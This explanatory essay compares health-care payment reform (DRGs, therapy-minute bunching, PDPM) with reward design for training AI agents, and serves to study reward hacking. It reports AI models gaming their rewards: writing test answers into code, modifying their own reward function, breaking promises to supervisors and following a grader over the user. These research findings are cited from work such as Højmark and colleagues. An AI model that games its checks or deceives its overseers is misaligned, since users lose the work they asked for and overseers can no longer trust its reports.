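# Rewarding Actions or Outcomes: What Health Care Payment Reform Suggests for Supervising AI Agents

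## Paying per service or per episode, supervising steps or results

Health care payers, which include governments, private insurers and employers, can pay a hospital or doctor for each service or pay a set amount for a whole case. Over the past four decades, many of them have moved from paying per service towards paying per case, and economists have measured how providers responded. Developers of AI agents now face a similar choice. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking steps such as reading files, editing code and running tests. Developers train agents with rewards. An action-level reward is given for each step regardless of the final result, while an outcome-level reward depends only on the final result.

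In both health care and AI, the designer of a reward sees only part of the work, and whoever does the work may find ways to earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Health care has a long record of it, which may help developers foresee how an agent will exploit a given reward. But economists studied organizations that need money to pay their staff, so applying their findings to a trained program is an inference.

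### Three ways to pay for care

Under per-service payment, which Americans usually call fee-for-service, a provider receives a fee for each visit, test or procedure. Under per-episode payment, it receives one preset amount for a whole case, such as a hospital stay or a joint replacement with its aftercare. Under per-person payment, or capitation, it receives a fixed monthly or yearly sum for each person on its list, however much care that person needs.

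*Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) places such arrangements on a scale of aggregation, the amount of work that a single payment covers. The scale runs from narrow (a fee for a single injection) to broad (one budget for everything an organization does). A patient who sees a doctor and then has a test from a nurse generates three payments in a narrow system (the consultation, the test, and the nurse's work in giving it) and perhaps one in a broader system. Countries differ a good deal in how much they aggregate payments. Canadian doctors mostly bill from a government fee schedule, while Dutch office-based doctors get much of their revenue per person.

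Per-service and per-episode payment differ in who keeps the savings and who bears the loss. Suppose a scan costs a hospital $200 to perform and the insurer's fee for it is $250. Under per-service payment, the hospital earns $50 by doing the scan, and the insurer saves $250 if the hospital skips it. Under per-episode payment, the scan brings in no extra money, so the hospital saves $200 by skipping it. The insurer's bill then depends only on the number of cases and how each is classified. Per-person payment also shifts the risk of more cases to the provider, since a second illness in the same year means more work for no more money.

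Per-service payment encourages padding, which means adding actions that earn reward but do not help the task. The broader payments encourage skimping, which means leaving out useful work that does not affect the reward. Acquatella and colleagues argue that providers have an incentive to do too much wherever payment exceeds marginal cost, the cost of doing one more, so the usual complaint that fee-for-service leads to excess care is about generous fees. If the fee for the scan is cut to $150, the hospital loses $50 each time, and a per-service system will produce too few scans. As examples of work that existing payment systems rarely compensate, they give counseling patients about smoking and planning care at the end of life.

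Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, once changed how it paid for Epogen, an anemia drug often given to dialysis patients. By 2010, Epogen was the largest drug expense in the part of Medicare that covers outpatient care. When Medicare paid for each dose, its fee exceeded what the drug cost providers, and they gave more of it than patients needed. Medicare then included the drug in a fixed payment that was the same whether or not the patient received any, and use fell. Acquatella and colleagues take the case from a 2023 study by Eliason and others. The fall shows that providers responded to the margin on each dose, though it does not by itself show that every dose they stopped giving was useless.

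### Medicare's price for a hospital stay

Before 1983 Medicare reimbursed hospitals for the costs they had incurred. Ma and Mak (2019), in *Incentives in Healthcare Payment Systems*, work through what follows from such a rule: if the insurer repays every dollar, the provider has no financial reason to spend effort on cutting cost. In 1983 Medicare began to pay a price set in advance for each stay. The price depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a class of hospital cases with similar expected cost. CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*, a page from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the core of the formula:

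payment for the stay = base rate × DRG weight

The base rate is a national dollar amount. The weight reflects the average resources that hospitals use to treat Medicare patients in that group, so Medicare pays twice as much for a group with a weight of 2 as for a group with a weight of 1. MedPAC's *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2025), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that Medicare adjusts the rates first for local wages and then for the type of case, based on the patient's clinical conditions and treatment.

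For the year that began on October 1, 2026, the base rate is $6,848.98 for operating costs plus $540.03 for capital costs, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary for Illinois hospitals. Both figures come from the August text of the rule. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) lists a correction notice dated September 29, and such notices can change the rates slightly.

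Take a hip or knee replacement in a patient without a major complication, which is DRG 470. CMS revises the weights every year. The sum here assumes a weight of 1.9, which is a round figure and not the official one for 2027. It puts the operating payment between the two averages, $12,538 and $13,696, that *DRG 470 Surgical*, an unofficial page of Medicare data for 2023, gives for this group. In a place with average wages the hospital receives:

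- operating: $6,848.98 × 1.9 = $13,013.06
- capital: $540.03 × 1.9 = $1,026.06
- total: $14,039.12

In an area where wages are 10 percent below average, Medicare cuts the labor part of the operating rate by 10 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary from an association of hospital finance managers, lists the labor part for low-wage areas as $4,246.37 and the rest as $2,602.61. The adjusted rate is $4,246.37 × 0.9 + $2,602.61 = $6,424.34, which lowers the operating payment for the new hip to $12,206.25.

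Patients in this group stayed just under two days on average in 2023, but Medicare pays the hospital the same amount for a patient who needs four. ACHI's *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), an overview from a health policy center in Arkansas, describes this arrangement as shifting the financial risk of long stays from Medicare to hospitals. But for most groups, Medicare covers 80 percent of any cost above the regular payment plus a threshold, which is $49,346 this year. Suppose the hip patient develops an infection and the stay costs $80,000, with no change of group and no other add-on payments. Medicare would add 80 percent of the $16,615 above the cutoff of about $63,385, bringing the hospital's total payment to about $27,300. The hospital would bear the remaining $52,700 or so, plus 20 percent of any further costs.

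The price also covers less than the word "episode" suggests. The consulting firm PYA's *Medicare Payment Primers* lists room and board, nursing, drugs, supplies and equipment as inside the payment, and physician services and care after discharge as outside it. A surgeon can therefore bill separately for an operation even when the hospital is paid a fixed price. Hospital outpatient care also starts from separate claims. According to ACHI, the hospital codes and claims for each service in a visit, and Medicare then groups the claims to set the payment. CMS has been making hospitals responsible for more of each episode. Its TEAM model, which began in January 2026, holds them accountable for the cost and quality of whole episodes of five kinds of surgery, and HFMA reports that a similar scheme for joint replacements will extend to most hospitals from October 2027.

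Studies of the 1983 reform found that average stays were about 25 percent longer under cost reimbursement than under the preset price, according to Ma and Mak. An early review by Coulam and Gaumer in 1991, cited by Acquatella and colleagues, likewise concluded that DRGs lowered costs and the intensity of treatment. The evidence on quality is much less settled. Ma and Mak call the average effect ambiguous, and Coulam and Gaumer cautioned that the early studies provided too little evidence about harm. Hospitals plainly did less per stay, but the payment formula does not measure whether patients were worse off as a result.

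Medicare pays an episode price for a treated case whether or not the patient recovers. This matters for the comparison with AI because an episode price is therefore not payment for results. The formula contains a base rate, a wage adjustment and a weight that tracks the resources such cases usually consume. "Complexity" can refer to those resources or to the patient's condition. CMS's *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRGs)* explains that clinicians use "complex case mix" to mean sicker patients, with poorer prognoses and a greater need for care. A gravely ill patient may need little expensive treatment, and a weight based on resources will then be low.

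Medicare runs quality programs on top of the formula, but the sums are small. HFMA puts the penalties for excess readmissions at 0.48 percent of Medicare payments to the hospitals concerned, and another program redistributes 2 percent of base operating payments according to performance scores.

A hospital paid a fixed price can still profit from providing good care. In Ma and Mak's model, it earns the price minus its cost on every patient, and better quality attracts more patients. If quality and cost control are the only things the hospital chooses, an insurer who sets the price correctly can get the right amount of both. This result depends on patients noticing quality and acting on it. An agent in training has no equivalent incentive, because the training software assigns its tasks and fixing one bug well does not bring it more bugs to fix. A developer who copied the episode price would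 therefore give the agent a reason to economize without the incentive that, in the model, maintains quality.

### How training rewards an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at tasks. The agent starts as a language model whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It makes several attempts at each training task, and these differ because it chooses each step with some randomness. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Over many thousands of rounds, the agent's behavior shifts towards whatever scored well.

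A simple version of the method pushes each attempt up or down by its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same task. Say the agent tries to fix a bug four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm pushes the steps of the successful attempt up with strength 0.75 and those of each failure down with strength 0.25. Every step in an attempt gets the same push, so a pointless detour in the successful attempt is pushed up and a sensible first step in a failed one is pushed down. It takes many attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

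The alternative is to score each step. A person can read and approve or reject it, or this can be done by a process reward model, which is trained to score the intermediate steps of another model's work. This feedback shows more exactly where the agent went right or wrong, but it takes more work to produce.

In 2022 Ought, a research organization building an AI research assistant, described this distinction in the widely cited *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It defines a process-based system as one that splits a task into parts a person can understand, with a supervisor checking the reasoning at each step. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together, using feedback only from the final result. In one of Ought's examples, an outcome-based system that advises on business decisions learns from business returns, and so from what looks good in hindsight. A process-based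 system for the same task learns to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known.

Another example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer first clarifies what kind of iron and what benefit the question is about, then finds candidate papers. For each paper, the reviewer checks whether the study population was similar to the person, whether the study was a randomized trial, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. The reviewer then drops the papers that fail and combines the findings of the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing whether iron works. An outcome-based trainer would need to know, for a great many questions, how people fared after following the advice.

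Ought prefers supervising process because some tasks, such as forecasts over decades, yield no outcome in time to train on, and because a capable system trained on a measured outcome will eventually have an incentive to game the measurement. The piece argues for this view but reports no experiment. It also concedes that outcome-trained systems have won out over the history of machine learning, and that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training adjusts their internal parts according to how well the whole network performs. Ought expects most real systems to fall somewhere between the two approaches. One such design for the business adviser imitates human choices but uses predicted long-term results to pick among options that look about equally good.

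### Three separate questions

Per-service payment matches process-based supervision only loosely, and it is wrong to pair per-episode payment with outcome-based supervision, because these labels mix up three choices that a designer can make separately.

Reward schemes differ in the size of the rewarded unit, which can be a step, a whole task, or everything the agent does in a month. They also differ in whether they reward activity or results. The table combines these two distinctions and gives a health care case and an AI case in each cell. The payments for results are invented examples.

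| | Reward for activity | Reward for a measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Small unit | A fee for each scan; a point for each step that a reviewer approves | A bonus for each blood-pressure reading below a target; a point for each edit that makes one more test pass |
| Large unit | A DRG payment for each stay; a point for each bug report that the agent closes | A payment only if the patient walks unaided after six months; a point for each bug that later tests show to be gone |

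Medicare's DRG payment sits at the bottom left and outcome-based supervision at the bottom right. Both use a large unit, so evidence on how hospitals behave under DRGs is relevant to the effects of covering a lot of work with one reward. It is much less relevant to the effects of making that reward depend on measured success.

The top left cell also groups together two different schemes. Fee-for-service pays for a service because it was delivered, whereas process-based supervision, in Ought's sense, rewards a step because a supervisor judged it to be good. Rewarding an agent for the number of steps it takes is close to fee-for-service. If a reviewer judges each step on its merits, the scheme is more like an insurer that reads the patient's notes before paying. Its resistance to padding then depends on how well the reviewer can distinguish useful steps from merely plausible ones.

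The remaining choice is who bears the cost of extra work. Ma and Mak represent this choice as a mixed payment of a fixed price plus a share of the actual cost.

payment = p + s × c

Here p is the fixed price, c is the cost of the service and s is a share between 0 and 1. Each extra dollar of cost leaves the provider 1 − s dollars worse off, so the provider bears all of it when s is 0 and the insurer does when s is 1. Medicare's rule for very costly stays fits the formula, with s at 0 up to the threshold and at 0.8 beyond it. The unit of payment is one hospital stay on both sides of the threshold, but the hospital's incentives are quite different. An AI developer can similarly combine a fixed reward per task with a reward tied to the actions taken.

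### A hundred bugs

In a simple example, an agent is given a list of 100 software bugs. Eighty are minor and take 5 steps each to fix; twenty are major and take 25 steps each. The whole list takes 80 × 5 + 20 × 25 = 900 steps, and each step deducts 1 point from the agent's total. The agent could be rewarded under one of three schemes. Scheme A awards 1.2 points for each approved step. Scheme B awards 9 points for each fixed bug of either size. Scheme C awards 5 points for each fixed minor bug and 25 for each fixed major one. If the agent fixes every bug, takes no needless steps and reports every bug correctly, its net points under each scheme are as follows.

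| Scheme | Reward earned | Cost of steps | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.2 per approved step | 1,080 | 900 | 180 |
| B: 9 per fixed bug | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| C: 5 per minor bug, 25 per major bug | 900 | 900 | 0 |

Scheme A is an action-level reward with a generous fee, since an extra approved step leaves the agent 0.2 points better off. Under B and C, an extra step leaves it 1 point worse off. Scheme B's 9 points per bug match the average number of steps on this list, 900 over 100 bugs, just as a flat price for every hospital stay would match the average cost of a stay. This allows cream-skimming, which means taking the cases that cost less than they pay and avoiding the rest. Scheme C applies the DRG formula, with a base rate of 9 and weights of 5/9 for a minor bug and 25/9 for a major one. It removes the difference in profit between the two kinds of bug, but someone now has to decide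 which bugs are major. This encourages upcoding, which means recording a case as more severe than it is so that it pays more.

Unlike Medicare's DRG payment, B and C reward the agent for fixing a bug, or at least for passing whatever check stands in for a fix, such as a set of tests. An exact copy of the DRG payment would reward the agent for every bug it worked on, fixed or not. The agent also exactly breaks even under B and C, so a full day's work scores no better than none. In practice, a developer would add a small margin, which the example omits to keep the sums simple.

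The set-up deducts 1 point per step, and this assumption needs more care than any other. A hospital has to pay its nurses whether or not the insurer takes that expense into account, but an agent in training has no expenses of its own. The developer pays for the computing time the agent uses, and this affects what the agent learns only if the developer subtracts it from the reward. Some training set-ups do this openly, with a penalty for each step or each word of output. Others do it indirectly, by giving less credit for late success or by cutting off attempts that run too long. Without any such penalty, the agent under scheme B earns the same 9 points for a major bug as for a minor one, and loses nothing by taking 25 steps over it, or 250. Under scheme A, its gain from each additional approved step rises from 0.2 points to 1.2.

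## Does evidence about paid providers apply to trained agents?

Economists describe the relation between an insurer and a hospital as a principal-agent problem, in which the insurer (the principal) delegates work to a hospital (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this framework to AI by comparing a reward function, the rule that assigns reward to behavior, to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, because the parties fail to foresee some situations, a court could not verify others, and drafting costs money. Reward designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a flawed reward as the normal case and ask how to design well despite it.

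The argument for using hospital evidence to predict how AI agents behave runs as follows:

1. Hospitals and AI agents both change their behavior in response to a measured reward.
2. Both have information about the case that the supervisor lacks.
3. Both can raise the measure without serving the goal behind it.
4. So if a payment rule has led hospitals to game it in some way, a similar reward will probably lead AI agents to do something similar.

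### How well the premises hold

In *Revisiting Incentive-Based Contracts*, the legal scholar Epstein (2017) sees little doubt that financial incentives can affect a significant percentage of physicians, even though they may also have altruistic reasons to give good care. Reward affects an AI agent more directly, because training builds in the agent's response to it. But only differences in reward affect training. The simple method described earlier compares each attempt with the average, so giving every attempt 100 extra points changes nothing. By contrast, a hospital could use an unconditional grant to hire nurses or avoid closure. Findings about what a payment depends on therefore apply better to agents than findings about how generous it is.

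Hospitals also know more than insurers, because they have examined the patient while the insurer mostly sees a claim. The "greedy doctor", a thought experiment from AI forums, describes an extreme version of this gap. A rich patient who knows no medicine has to hire a doctor who cares only about money. A doctor paid for each illness found will always find one, a doctor paid for a clean bill of health will always give one, and a doctor paid a flat fee has no reason to examine anybody. The patient could hire two doctors and pay one when both report illness and the other when both report health. Both could earn money by reporting honestly, but they could also do so by always reporting the opposite of the truth, or by alternating between the two reports. Even paying for each year that the patient stays alive would reward a doctor who kept the patient in a coma.

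Few clinicians are like this, and real insurers have auditors and medical advisers. But the gap exists for AI agents too. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons. An agent has read material that its supervisor has not, nobody can easily interpret the computation inside it, and its explanation of a decision may not match the reasoning that produced the decision. A developer can record every visible step, but there is little point in delegating a task if reading the record takes longer than doing the task.

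A developer still has advantages over an insurer because it can run the same agent on the same bug a thousand times, or plant bugs whose fix it already knows. An insurer never sees the same illness treated twice in the same patient. The information gap is therefore narrower in training, where the developer often knows the correct fix, than when the agent works on a customer's new problem.

Both trained agents and paid workers can raise the measure without serving the goal, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example of each. OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to go in circles collecting points from targets without finishing the race. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. Economists analyze the repair shop with the multitask model, in which rewarding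 work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that is harder to measure.

### Training is not a contract

A hospital reads a contract and then decides what to do, whereas training changes the agent itself, which may never have seen the rule that scores it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why hospitals and agents can still behave in much the same way. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside the model lead to high scores, regardless of motive. An agent could do equally well in training whether it wants reward, uses reward as a means to some long-term aim, or has a set of habits that happen to score well. A developer can therefore predict that training will favor padding just from knowing that padded attempts score higher.

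The difference does affect timing. A hospital can respond to a new price on the day it takes effect, while an agent starts to pad only after some padded attempts have scored well, so gaming is less likely early in training. It is also harder to remove afterwards. Medicare could reduce the use of Epogen by changing how it paid for the drug, but an agent's habits are in its parameters and remain there when the reward is gone.

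Nobody pays a model, and it also need not want reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that people bring their own interests to a job, whereas an AI agent's goal comes from its designer, but they argue that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. Their argument assumes that the agent pursues the stated reward. Turner (2022) disputes this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and does not expect the usual training methods to produce one. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites the writer Gwern for the opposing view that a broad range of training algorithms do make reward the target.

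Turner's later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model could modify its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner says models do often find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. A reader replied that the two behaviors are basically equivalent unless the agent gets a chance to overwrite the reward itself. For someone choosing a reward, the reader is largely right, because an agent that writes in the test answers has gamed the reward whether or not reward was its goal.

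An agent's goals matter more once it knows how it is scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores it, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

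The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 24 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than the levels, because both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than usual, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The method also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the results do suggest that training can make a model more like a hospital that knows what its contract rewards, which makes gaming more likely.

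### What restrains a hospital

Professional ethics and the law keep providers from exploiting every gap in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it might mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling guilty. A robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breakage ignores the vase. By this argument, AI agents are more likely than providers to game their rewards, so the hospital record understates how much gaming to expect from them.

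However, language models learn a lot about human norms from text, and developers also train them to be honest. Most current models would probably avoid the vase. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than the versions saved during training, and a commenter tentatively attributes this to later safety training.

Reward can also weaken restraint. Epstein cites a 1971 experiment in which college students who had been paid to solve puzzles stopped solving them for free. Højmark and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by an average of 86 percentage points in a version trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases a developer or payer would be wrong to assume that good conduct will stay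 the same when the reward changes.

Developers can more easily imitate the fear of prosecution. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, an offender compares the gain with the penalty times the chance of getting caught. Suppose that upcoding a stay brings in $5,000, that auditors catch one false claim in 50, and that the fine is $300,000. The expected fine is then $6,000, which is more than the gain. A developer can deduct points when a reviewer catches an agent in a false report. If the report gains 5 points and reviewers catch one in 50, the deduction has to exceed 250 points. But a hospital manager can fear a fine before anyone imposes it, whereas a deduction affects training only when it occurs. If reviewers catch so few false reports, most groups of attempts will contain no deduction, and false reports will score best in those groups.

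Penalizing one kind of gaming can also increase another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulated hospitals whose coders weigh extra payment against audit penalties and ethical pressure. When audits stopped upcoding, the selection of easy patients more than doubled. The simulated providers follow formulas the researchers wrote, so the result illustrates a mechanism and does not measure the behavior of real hospitals.

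There is a separate dispute about whether the law could restrain a deployed agent. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues that fears of losing control to AI agents do not fit what economists know about agency failures. Stuart Armstrong replies in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuse by powerful AI, and Armstrong does not think we can count on them.

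### Leaving and searching

A hospital that loses money on an insurer's patients can stop taking them, so the insurer has to pay enough to keep hospitals in the program. An agent in training cannot leave, so a developer can use tight rewards and heavy penalties. This removes one reason for the generous fees that encourage padding, which should make gaming less likely.

But an agent can still quit within a task. Scheme B from the bug example gives 9 points for any fixed bug and deducts 1 point per step. Suppose the agent tries the same major bug four times. On one attempt it fixes the bug in 25 steps and scores −16. On the other three it gives up after 2 steps and scores −2. The average is −5.5, so training makes the successful attempt less likely, with strength 10.5, and each of the others more likely, with strength 3.5. The agent learns to give up on major bugs, much as a hospital might turn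 away expensive patients.

An agent in training also tries far more behaviors than any hospital could. If a trick turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts, it will appear about 100 times in a million attempts even without reinforcement, and reinforcement makes it more common each time it succeeds. This makes gaming more likely in AI, including kinds that no hospital has tried.

Mallen and Shlegeris think that chance still misses many hacks, and that many current models finish training without some that would have scored well because they never tried them. A model may never hit on a trick that takes ten exact steps by random trial, while a billing consultant can work it out from the rulebook. This limit weakens as models get better at reasoning about their graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by the safety lab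 Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 reasoned more about how it was graded or overseen over part of its training. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes their statement that successful reward hacking remained very low over the same period, so reasoning about the grader is evidently not enough to exploit it.

### Training, instructing and buying

The analogy works differently for a developer who trains an agent, a user who tells a finished agent how it will be scored, and a customer who pays a company for an agent's work.

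Training an agent by reward encourages behavior similar to what paying a provider encourages, such as padding the work when padded attempts score better. But findings that depend on a hospital's costs apply only where the developer penalizes the agent for the steps it takes.

A deployed agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, and it may receive no reward for what it does. Telling it about a scoring rule is like announcing a new fee schedule to someone who will never receive the fees. Its response depends on what earlier training taught it to do with such information. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 followed the grader. In another, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user. The researchers chose these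 transcripts as illustrations, so they show that both responses occur, but not how often. Evidence about provider payment is a poor guide here, and a user would learn more by testing the particular model.

Paying a company that sells an AI agent's work is the closest case to paying a hospital, because the company also has costs and owners, can refuse business, and can be sued for fraud. Suppose a firm sells customer support from an AI agent. If it charges per message, it has a reason to prolong conversations. If it charges per resolved complaint, it can count customers who gave up as resolved, or avoid clients whose customers have difficult problems.

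In an example from Rauba and colleagues, an employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. On a fixed wage, the miner takes it easy, and the employer expects to make $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a good find makes hard work worthwhile and raises expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus is necessary because the miner would rather not work hard. Similarly, a support company pays for each extra minute its agent runs, so it has a reason to skimp unless the customer rewards the extra work. The company may also train the agent on the same measure it bills by, which would add the pressures of training to those of payment. It can also change every copy of its agent overnight, while a hospital has to persuade its doctors to change.

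Even in this setting, the direction of a provider's response is a safer guide than its size. Carlier and Davidson (2020) warn in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that results in agency theory depend heavily on the details of each model. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so the theory offers little help if the AI is much more capable than its supervisor.

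The table lists what a designer can borrow in each setting, as an inference from the arguments above.

| Setting | Borrow | Borrow only on a condition | Do not borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent by reward | Padding, where an extra action earns more than it costs; upcoding, where the agent's own report sets the reward | Cream-skimming, if the agent can choose tasks or give up; skimping, if the reward charges for steps | The size and speed of hospitals' responses |
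| Telling a deployed agent how it is scored | Nothing as a firm prediction | All four kinds of gaming, if tests show that this model follows the stated score | The deterrent effect of fines |
| Paying a company for its agent's work | All four kinds of gaming | The size of a response, as a first guess, if costs and contract terms are similar | The restraint that comes from clinicians' professional ethics |

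## Nursing-home therapy, paid by the minute and then by diagnosis

Medicare first paid US skilled nursing facilities for how much treatment they gave, and later for what kind of patient they treated. These facilities look after people who have left hospital but still need daily nursing or rehabilitation, for instance after a stroke or a broken hip. MedPAC's *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026) counts about 14,400 of them in 2024, roughly three quarters for-profit. They provided 1.5 million stays under traditional Medicare that year, for which the program and its patients paid $31 billion.

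*Implementation of US Post-Acute Care Payment Reform and COVID-19 Policies* recounts that DRGs gave hospitals a reason to discharge patients sooner, often to nursing facilities, and that Medicare spending shifted toward those facilities too. In 1997 Congress passed a law that replaced cost reimbursement for nursing facilities with preset rates, as DRGs had done for hospitals.

### Paying for minutes

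From 1998 until October 2019, Medicare paid these facilities a daily rate that depended largely on how many minutes of physical, occupational and speech therapy a patient received in a week. A patient with at least 500 minutes could qualify for the "very high" class, and one with at least 720 minutes for the "ultra-high" class. The rate stayed the same between the two thresholds.

For patients who needed a moderate amount of help with daily activities, Medicare paid an average of $492 a day in the ultra-high class and $336 in the very high class, according to CMS's *Medicare Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Transparency Data (CY2013)* (2016). Providing the 720th minute of therapy therefore raised the facility's payment by roughly $1,090 a week, while the 719th and 721st minutes added nothing.

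Facilities often recorded just enough therapy to reach a payment threshold. In the ultra-high class, 65 percent of assessments recorded between 720 and 730 minutes, and in the very high class, 51 percent recorded between 500 and 510. At 215 providers, every ultra-high assessment recorded between 720 and 730 minutes. CMS gave its auditors approval to investigate. The practice had spread over years. CMS's *Observations on Therapy Utilization Trends* (2014) shows that the share of all assessments recording 720 to 739 minutes rose from 5 percent in fiscal year 2005 to 33 percent in 2013.

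Economists call such a cluster bunching. Patients' needs vary continuously and nothing clinical happens at 720 minutes, so bunching is good evidence that payment influenced the schedule. It does not show whether patients got too much therapy or too little. A facility might have padded one patient's therapy from 650 minutes to 722 and cut another's from 800 to 722 because it was paid nothing extra for the last 78 minutes.

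A developer could look for the same pattern in an agent's records, though this is an inference from nursing homes. If the agent earns a bonus for running at least ten tests on each bug, a spike at exactly ten would suggest that it is responding to the bonus rather than to the bug. The absence of a spike would be only weak evidence against padding. If Medicare had paid a generous fee for every minute, facilities might have padded therapy just as much but spread the extra minutes smoothly across patients.

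### Paying for diagnoses

On October 1, 2019, Medicare stopped using therapy minutes to set its payment rate. Under the new Patient-Driven Payment Model (PDPM), the rate depends on the main reason for treatment, the patient's other illnesses, and how well the patient can manage daily activities on admission. Medicare calculates the rate by adding six daily amounts. Five vary with the patient's classification: physical therapy, occupational therapy, speech therapy, nursing, and a group of other items that includes drugs. The sixth is the same for every patient.

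CMS's *Medicare Program; Prospective Payment System and Consolidated Billing for Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026), the proposed rule for the year that began in October 2026, lists a speech therapy payment for facilities in cities that ranges from $18.51 a day for the lowest-paying group of patients to $115.10 for the highest, before an adjustment for local wages. The facility receives the same amount however much speech therapy the patient gets. The difference between the two groups is almost $2,900 over 30 days, and a patient's group depends on what the facility records about the patient.

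The proposed rule also works through a 30-day stay at an imaginary facility in Frederick, Maryland:

| Days of the stay | Payment per day |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $1,086.20 |
| 4 to 20 | $748.45 |
| 21 to 27 | $744.43 |
| 28 to 30 | $740.41 |
| Whole stay | $23,414.49 |

Medicare pays more for the first three days because it triples the part of the payment that covers drugs. PDPM still pays by the day rather than by the episode, so a 31st day would bring in about $740 more, and a facility can still gain by keeping a patient longer. MedPAC puts the facilities' average margin on these patients at 24 percent in 2024.

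Medicare paid nursing homes by the day both before and after the reform. It changed only the basis for the daily rate, which now depends on how the patient is described instead of what treatment is given. This makes the case unusually useful for someone designing a reward, since most payment reforms also change the size of the unit being paid for.

Paying by the day also creates a threshold, because Medicare covers the first 20 days in full and the patient owes a daily copayment from day 21 ($217 in 2026). MedPAC found that 3.6 percent of stays in 2023 ended on day 20, compared with 2.5 percent on day 19 and 2.6 percent on day 21. The facility's rate barely changes at the threshold, but some patients leave to avoid the copayment, and facilities can discharge those who do not pay it.

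### Less therapy

Therapy time fell as soon as nursing homes were no longer paid by the minute. Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues (2026), in *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes*, examined 3.5 million stays between January 2018 and September 2021. On days when patients had therapy, they received an average of 122.2 minutes before the reform and 96.5 minutes in the five months after it. The average fell again, to 87.7 minutes, during the pandemic.

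Part of the first drop may come from a change in the records. For stays before October 2019, the researchers had to piece the minutes together from periodic assessments, while for later stays they could use a new total for the whole stay. Rahman, White and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization*, avoided this problem by using an assessment from the first days of the stay, which Medicare required under both systems. They studied 201,084 patients with a broken hip, a group with substantial therapy needs. Using regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden change on the day the rules changed, they estimated that therapy fell by 12.3 minutes a day, or about 13 percent.

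The bunching also disappeared. Before the reform, more than 55 percent of the hip patients received just enough therapy for the ultra-high class. Afterwards, weekly minutes formed a bell-shaped curve that peaked between 451 and 500. A minute of therapy now costs the facility money and earns none, so the fall in minutes shows that the old rates had kept therapy above the level facilities would choose without extra pay. It does not show whether that level is enough for patients.

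A small increase in shared therapy sessions fits the same account. Under the old system, CMS credited each patient in a group session with only a quarter of the time. After the reform, the hip patients' average time in group and other shared sessions, which are cheaper per patient, rose from 0.3 to 3 minutes a day.

### More diagnoses

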